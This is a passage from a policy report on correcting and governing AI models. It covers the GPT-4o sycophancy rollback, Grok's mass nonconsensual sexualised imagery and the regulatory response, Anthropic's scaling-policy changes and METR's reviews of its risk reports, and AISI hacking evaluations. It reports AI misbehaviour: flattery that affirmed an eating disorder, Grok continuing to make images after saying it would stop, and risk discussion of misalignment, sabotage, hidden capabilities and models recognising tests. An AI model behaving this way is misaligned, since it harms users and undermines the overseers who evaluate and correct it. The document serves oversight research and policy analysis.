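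Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies stay silent because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later, though they have no direct evidence that this explains any particular case. They think researchers outside the private programmes have nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak. That seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offers a form for reporting them.

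### Models that anyone can download

All these repairs require the developer to control the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit code, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its K2 models. Moonshot could add a filter to its own website, but not to copies on other people's computers.

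The developer can still release a corrected version and publish a notice listing the affected versions. Websites that distribute the model can attach a warning or remove the old version, and companies that run it for customers can add their own filters. Many people have also trained modified versions under different names, and these may inherit the flaw, so a coordinator would need to trace them too.

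Whether people install the correction depends on whom the flaw hurts. If planted text can hijack the model, a business that uses it has good reason to update, as it would with ordinary software. If the model helps people make weapons, those who want that help will keep the old copy. They may not need a jailbreak, since anyone with the weights can remove many safeguards with a little further training.

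An embargo on a flaw in an open model is useful when the flaw endangers the model's users, because hosts and businesses can prepare before attackers learn of it. When a flaw helps people misuse the model, secrecy can slow the spread of the method, but no later fix will make the method safe to publish. Developers can best deal with such flaws before release, and outside researchers can help only if they have access to the model by then.

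## Correcting a model after release: GPT-4o and Grok

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. xAI could also have changed Grok for every user at once, but it restricted the chatbot in steps, and months later journalists were still finding such images on its website.

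### The GPT-4o update

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version agreed with users far too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

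OpenAI's staff monitored early use and by Sunday 27 April saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the effect. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The cause was how OpenAI trains a model after its main training run. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If someone asks about a plan to leave a steady job and sell handmade candles, a frank answer about the risks may get fewer thumbs-up than an enthusiastic one, which would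 teach the model to be enthusiastic.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A few days later, the company gave a more detailed but less certain explanation. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and outsiders could not check it without repeating the training.

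### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release, and most of the results were good. Its automated tests covered mathematics, coding and conversation, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, rather than harm to ordinary users who want reassurance about a bad idea.

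OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that had helped to distort the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well.

The best warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before release. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's managers gave more weight to favourable numbers than to an unease the testers could not measure, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

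OpenAI then promised to change its release rules:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement and the user trials look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

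The first rule deals directly with the mistake of April, but OpenAI still decides how much a tester's unease counts.

### Whether the changes held

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, published in July 2025, compared what OpenAI had said with what it had done and identified areas that might need more scrutiny. Most of the later evidence comes from OpenAI. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o had given sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time on prompts designed to provoke them, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5. Later that month, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that the model was too formal, and reported no rise in sycophancy in its tests. In October it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests for new models.

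OpenAI has since built the test it lacked and used it on at least one small change to a model's personality. But the company made these measurements itself, and they don't show whether a bad result would stop a release that users liked.

The 14.5% figure also suggests that the rollback removed a bad update without fixing the underlying fault. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* similarly cites Rolling Stone's reporting on people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and notes that this was happening before the April update made it much worse.

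### How many images Grok made

In January 2026 xAI owned both Grok and the social network X. Anyone on X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, a reprint from The Independent, dates the photo-editing feature to 29 December 2025. Requests surged two days later, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Many users asked Grok to remove the clothes from pictures of women and children.

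*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, separately estimated how many were sexualised. The table also uses the Center's figures, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

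| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Method | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images; journalists checked a selection | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
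| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimate | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The two estimates are compatible, because the Center counted more kinds of image over two more days. Neither estimate measures how many images were made without consent. The Center's definition includes people in swimwear, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether the people shown had agreed. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves.

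The Center also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, extrapolating from 101 in its sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the estimate as a minimum and calls all the images child sexual abuse material, a legal category that may be narrower than the Center's.

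### What xAI restricted

| Date (2026) | Restriction | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January (reports differ) | Only paying users can have Grok make images on X | Subscribers could still undress people; Grok's own website and app were unaffected |
| 14 January | Grok's X account refuses all users who ask it to put real people in revealing clothing; xAI blocks such images by location where they are illegal | Free users could still edit images through a button on X, and on Grok's website and app |

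Futurism pointed out at the time that the first restriction still let people make these images if they paid. xAI justified it by saying it could hold paying users accountable. The second restriction went further, but the Associated Press article *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reports that the agency's journalists found gaps the next morning, when a free account in California could still produce images of people in bikinis. A week later, according to Conger and colleagues, Grok's X account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

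Nine Reuters journalists then tested Grok with prompts that described realistic abuse, as reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Malwarebytes, a security company, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) and, five days later, for 29 of 43 (67%). In 31 of the first 45 cases, the journalists had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. The fall in the rate could easily be chance in so small a test. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused the same prompts, so refusing was clearly technically possible.

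In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to bypassing the restrictions circulated openly. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February, told investors that the legal risks from Grok exceeded €460 million.

### What regulators did

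Asian governments acted most forcefully. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and the Philippines followed within days. All three restored access by early February after assurances from the company. A block stops people from getting harmful images through the service, but it also cuts off those who use the chatbot for other purposes.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have a site blocked.

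A gap in the law limits what Ofcom can investigate, because Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. Ofcom can investigate X if Grok undresses a woman in a photograph there, but it explained on 3 February that it generally cannot investigate the making of the same picture in a private conversation on the separate Grok app. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation of X and xAI that day. On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create such an image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

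Ofcom demanded information from X and, according to Digital Policy Alert, planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. Ofcom also found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography, and X fixed this. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator had not reached even a provisional decision after nine months, though it promised another update by the end of the year.

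Ofcom thinks it needs a power to act faster. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the head of Ofcom's online safety work explains that a temporary court order requires about as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026). He suggests letting Ofcom itself order a company to act provisionally in urgent cases, with safeguards. In January, such a power might have let Ofcom order X to suspend photo editing during the investigation.

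The EU opened its case two weeks after Britain. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 26 January, the European Commission said it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a very large platform to assess its risks every year, and again before it introduces a feature that could have a critical effect on them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission accepts that X could leave Grok out of its risk reports, any platform could avoid reassessing its risks when it adds a risky feature by treating that feature as a separate service.

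The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. That week, an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the answer when the EU has not finished enforcing the old ones. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, support the ban but point out that the EU lacks a fixed deadline for platforms to remove sexual deepfakes, while Britain and the United States now require removal within 48 hours. They also found that most of this material is on small sites, often outside Europe, which the EU's strictest duties do not cover.

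### The two corrections compared

| | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Two days after full release | Unclear when xAI recognised the problem; governments were protesting within about a week |
| First correction | Three days after the release began | 10 or 11 days after photo editing began |
| Main correction | Complete after about five days | After 16 days |
| Who forced it | OpenAI decided, after users complained | Victims, the press and governments |
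| How complete it was | The update was gone, but some sycophancy remained | Partial; gaps remained in June |
| What could not be undone | Decisions people had made on bad advice | Humiliation, and copies of the images |

The fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o was harder to recognise than Grok's, because one flattering answer looks harmless and the pattern appears only across many conversations, most of them private. Grok's images were public from the start, and its owner had helped to make the feature popular. By 6 January, Chan (2026) was reporting in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world had protested.

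xAI did not explain what made it act, but the timing points to outside pressure. The first restriction came as Ofcom's deadline arrived, and the second on the day California's attorney general announced an investigation. The delay was costly because Grok was making about 270,000 sexualised images a day, on the Center's estimate. At that average rate, it made more than a million during the four days that Ofcom gave X to reply.

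Neither company could reverse the harm already done. OpenAI did not say how many people had received dangerous advice or whether it had tried to contact them. The harm from Grok is easier to trace, and some of it continued after the restrictions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still public on 15 January. People with a direct link could open some images even after X had removed the posts. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over explicit deepfakes of herself. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, she says that Grok's replies acknowledged that she did not consent and said it would stop, but it kept producing the images.

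### What a rollback needs, and what it costs

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because everyone used it through OpenAI's servers, the company had kept a working copy of the earlier version, and its managers were willing to restore it. Without that copy, OpenAI would have had to rely on a changed system prompt while it trained and tested a replacement.

xAI controlled its service too, and it could have switched off photo editing without retraining anything. That would have ended the flood on X, though not all of Grok's sexual content, since an older "spicy mode" already let users make explicit material. What it lacked was the will. On 6 January X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. OpenAI had an easier choice, because users were mocking the new ChatGPT and few had come to depend on it in four days.

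A rollback also discards an update's improvements. OpenAI had combined its changes into one model, so it could not remove the flattery and keep the fresher data. Releasing changes separately would allow more precise corrections, but OpenAI would have more versions to test, and some faults appear only when changes are combined. A complete halt to photo editing on Grok would also have stopped people from altering pictures of themselves or of a landscape.

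Correcting a model gets harder the longer people use it, as OpenAI learned when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had built their work around the older model or grown attached to its manner, and some described losing it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that removing models so suddenly had been a mistake. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave two weeks' notice. Such notice is considerate when a model is merely old, but it adds two weeks of harm when a model is hurting people, so a developer has to find the fault before many users have come to rely on the model.

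## Anthropic's safety policy and its repeated risk assessments

OpenAI and xAI corrected their chatbots only after the faults had reached the public. A company with a safety framework tries to act sooner by deciding in advance which dangerous abilities to test its models for and what to do if a model has one. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Since February 2026, the policy has also required regular public reports on how dangerous the company's models are. Anthropic writes these rules, judges whether it has met them and decides when to change them.

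### Thresholds and safeguards

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards. For example, if a model could help people with modest resources make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to block such requests and better protect the model's weights from theft. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

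GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

These commitments had some effect. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests because ASL-3 required them. The company put the ASL-3 safeguards into force in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required frontier developers to publish theirs.

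### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons.

One problem with Anthropic's safety policy was that its thresholds proved much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either, since making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to help settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had adopted the stricter safeguards anyway as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to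 act.

Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models crossed the thresholds, but the US federal government had come to put competitiveness and growth first.

Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

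The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. It also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

The difficulty of measuring a model's abilities is a weak reason for dropping a promise to pause, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could also choose to wait. The difficulty of acting alone is a better reason, because if a company promises to stop until it achieves something impossible, and its rivals promise nothing, they may continue without it. Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. It deserves some credit for refusing to do so, but it no longer has a rule that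 requires it to stop when its safeguards fall short.

### A rule that its author can change

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange from October in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, charged that version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. He also criticised the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to meet disclosure laws such as California's, because it has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

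Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that both documents needed flexibility. He listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if its models are among the best, which would be hard if it paused alone for long. This strategy is coherent, but it gives the company a continuing reason not to pause.

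The critics argue more generally that a company can weaken a policy as easily as it can improve it. Project Zero also rewrote its disclosure policy, but that policy sets deadlines for software suppliers. Anthropic benefits directly from any rule it relaxes because its policy applies to itself. Version 2.2, for example, took effect about a week before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and it made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by narrowing the range of insiders that Anthropic had to stop from stealing a model. The change may have been sensible, since few companies can protect their secrets from every trusted employee.

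Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions in the 29 months before version 3.0, and four more between April and July 2026. Anthropic publishes recent versions with the changes marked, so outsiders can see when a rule has been weakened and criticize the change, but they cannot block it.

### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

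Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, which lets critics challenge them one at a time. Among other things, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let them do harm without being noticed, and that the misbehaviour it already knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It also argues that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its controls would probably stop a catastrophe arising from most other kinds of misalignment.

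Anthropic lists ways its assessment could be wrong. Models may hide more ability than it believes, their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, and they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The last possibility undermines much of the other evidence, since a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors but adds little independent scrutiny.

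The conclusions were less reassuring than in February. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than in February, because the models now scored too high on the best tests for those tests to measure improvement.

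The classifier gap is a good argument for repeating assessments. If Anthropic had assessed each model only once, at release, the mistaken rating might have gone uncorrected. Readers of the earlier assessment also relied on a safeguard that was not fully working.

### METR's reviews

METR, the non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's agents, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since a pilot report in 2025. That report concerned sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people it works for. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

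| Assessment | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, automated research | Risk very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| August 2026, misalignment | Risk low | Tentatively agreed, but could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| August 2026, automated research | Risk low | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might already have passed |

In its review of the February report, METR (2026) criticised a survey in which Anthropic had asked staff how they used Claude Opus 4.6. The sample was small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field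 of research.

METR used similar evidence in its separate review of the same model's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR's confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. Such evidence is useful but incomplete. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had been involved in one of its test incidents in January, before METR wrote its review. A model that has never been released has no record of public use.

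METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, which contains material missing from the public one. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

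Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't carry out a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims, but this reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable. Continued confidence will then depend on Anthropic showing that its safeguards or training are good enough to keep the risk low.

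Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can have good reasons to withhold details, such as to avoid showing attackers where a monitor fails, but here the omissions made Anthropic look safer. The public learned of this only because someone outside the company had read both versions.

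### More access, and who controls it

METR's access has improved. Since 15 October, six of its staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The six have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, a more worrying conclusion than the company's own.

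The same day, METR released a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement of what the evidence means.

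Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with people from AI laboratories. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't remove them.

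METR has criticised Anthropic in print, which counts against the suggestion that it is merely friendly. Gyges is right about its authority, however, because METR can publish a finding that a threshold may have been crossed but can't make Anthropic act on it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators who examined OpenAI's agents, thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety claims is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). An auditor needs a standard to check against, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on those tests. She therefore wants companies to publish the underlying evidence, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

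### How quickly an assessment ages

Even a sound assessment describes models that a company may soon replace. The August report covered models up to 15 July, a month before it was published, and Mowshowitz discusses this gap in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's review of the misalignment section came out 97 days after 15 July. In its June 2026 progress report, METR argues for assessing a company periodically instead of assessing each model once at release. Periodic assessment also covers models that a company uses only internally, like the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

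The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hacking tests show how much can change in a few months. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and records how far a model gets when it attacks them on its own. One of the smaller networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps from first access to full control. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported soon afterwards that an OpenAI model had completed the same network.

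By 1 December two OpenAI models had beaten the Institute's hardest network. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run. The network was hardened, with no planted way in, and the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face in July, never succeeded.

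These results overstate what the models could do to a well-defended company. AISI notes that its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. The models' safeguards were also off in December, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the April tests had no active defenders either, so their absence doesn't explain the progress between the two dates.

Progress can look sudden because an attack fails if any step fails. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of 32 steps and can't retry. At 90% per step, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 98%, it does so about 52% of the time. A tester who saw only the final result would see a large jump in success after a modest improvement in reliability at each step.

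For steadier measures, the error in an old result can be estimated from its age. If an ability doubles every three months, a six-month-old result understates it by a factor of four. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Doubling time | Understatement after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
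| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

The first two rates are real estimates. The Institute measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, in hours of a human expert's work. The faster this horizon grows, the sooner an assessment goes out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the Institute estimated that the horizon for hacking was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted.

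If models' time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months, it would have doubled between 15 July, when the August report's coverage ended, and early December. Anthropic's schedule allows up to six months between reports. Risk does not necessarily rise as fast as ability, because safeguards may improve too, but a "low" rating from July may no longer be accurate in December.

More frequent testing helps only if the tests can still measure what the models can do. In March 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the uncertainty ranged from 8.5 to 55 hours because METR had too few sufficiently long tasks. METR might therefore have been unable to tell if the next model doubled the true figure.

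### Harm that cannot be undone

The main objection to agile governance is that people can't learn from a failure they can't recover from. Collingridge's trial and error depended on mistakes having tolerable consequences. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could shut down would not meet that condition. Reporting such an event within 15 days, or even within an hour, would do little good.

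Small risks also add up when a company keeps taking them. Suppose each new generation of models carries a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, even if all the earlier ones were safe. An assessor might reasonably call that risk low each time, but the chance of at least one disaster over ten generations is almost 10%.

In its August report, Anthropic assesses its controls against irreversible threats separately from those against reversible ones. If a model has quietly damaged code, a monitor that reads logs afterwards can help, since staff can restore the old version. The monitor can't retrieve model weights that have already left the company, so a control against that threat has to stop the weights from leaving.

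One reply from supporters of agile governance is that thresholds can trigger action before any harm occurs. While preparing its Astra model, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily before release. But such a threshold works only if the company tests for the right ability in time and then does what the threshold requires. Anthropic's experience with biology also shows how hard it can be to know whether a model has crossed one.

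Staged release limits how many people can misuse a model before its faults are known. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of the public. This gives defenders more time, though perhaps not much. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in AISI's hacking evaluations. AISI has since found a narrower gap, but it can't say whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability as quickly. Staged release also doesn't reduce the risks before release, when developers run their strongest models with the fewest safeguards.

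Developers can learn from near misses without a catastrophe. The summer's test incidents did limited damage and led Anthropic to change its security and alignment practices. The company attributed them partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, two faults it had already described in its models. Both could matter far more in a more capable model. But near misses come from models that fail early and visibly. A model that understood its situation well enough to avoid harmful actions until they were likely to succeed would give no such warning.

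Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on defences outside the laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on the models' abilities. If they are right, there is time to strengthen institutions. For instance, hospitals could keep systems that work when their computers fail, and public health agencies could prepare to detect outbreaks sooner. Such measures help whichever model causes the harm, including an open-weight model that its developer cannot recall. They can turn some disasters into recoverable accidents, but they take years to put in place and would be less useful if AI systems began to improve much faster than institutions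 can.

### The case for prohibition

People who want some systems banned in advance think these replies leave too much to chance. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

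The best argument for such a ban is that it is easier to reverse than the harm it is meant to prevent. If the banned technology would have been safe, people lose its benefits for some years, but a later Congress can lift the ban. Permitting a technology that destroys human control may be a mistake that nobody can correct. On this view, people who value learning from mistakes should prefer a ban wherever permitting the technology would be irreversible if it proved to be a mistake.

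Anthropic's record supplies much of the evidence for this argument. The company promised to pause, but found that it couldn't measure its thresholds clearly or meet the highest safeguards alone. It then dropped the promise and kept building more capable models. It judged the remaining risk low, but its outside reviewers doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. A law that bound every American developer would at least remove the fear of falling behind a domestic rival. Some people in the industry also want to slow down. Cotra writes that a number of researchers and leaders now think the risk of losing control is urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon, and Amodei published an essay in September called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

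People who make this argument can understate the drawbacks of a ban. It could delay treatments for people who are ill now, and an American law would not bind developers in China. Lawmakers also have to define what they are banning. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. If the bill covered only more advanced systems, regulators would need to recognise a dangerous model before it was finished, which is the same measurement problem companies have with their thresholds.

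In November Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This measure is narrower and closer to the danger that worries many researchers, but it is not much easier to define. AI already does some of the work of developing new models at Anthropic, and Calvin's list of complaints included the claim that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. A regulator would have to decide how much of this work is too much for AI to do. METR's researchers had just spent weeks inside the company studying that question. They and Anthropic's staff remained unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, and most of the best evidence is still secret.

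## Pre-approved changes to AI medical devices

Anthropic can change its safety policy without outside approval, but a company that sells medical devices in the United States needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software can count as a device if, for example, it analyses scans to help doctors make a diagnosis. The FDA authorises a particular version, and the manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

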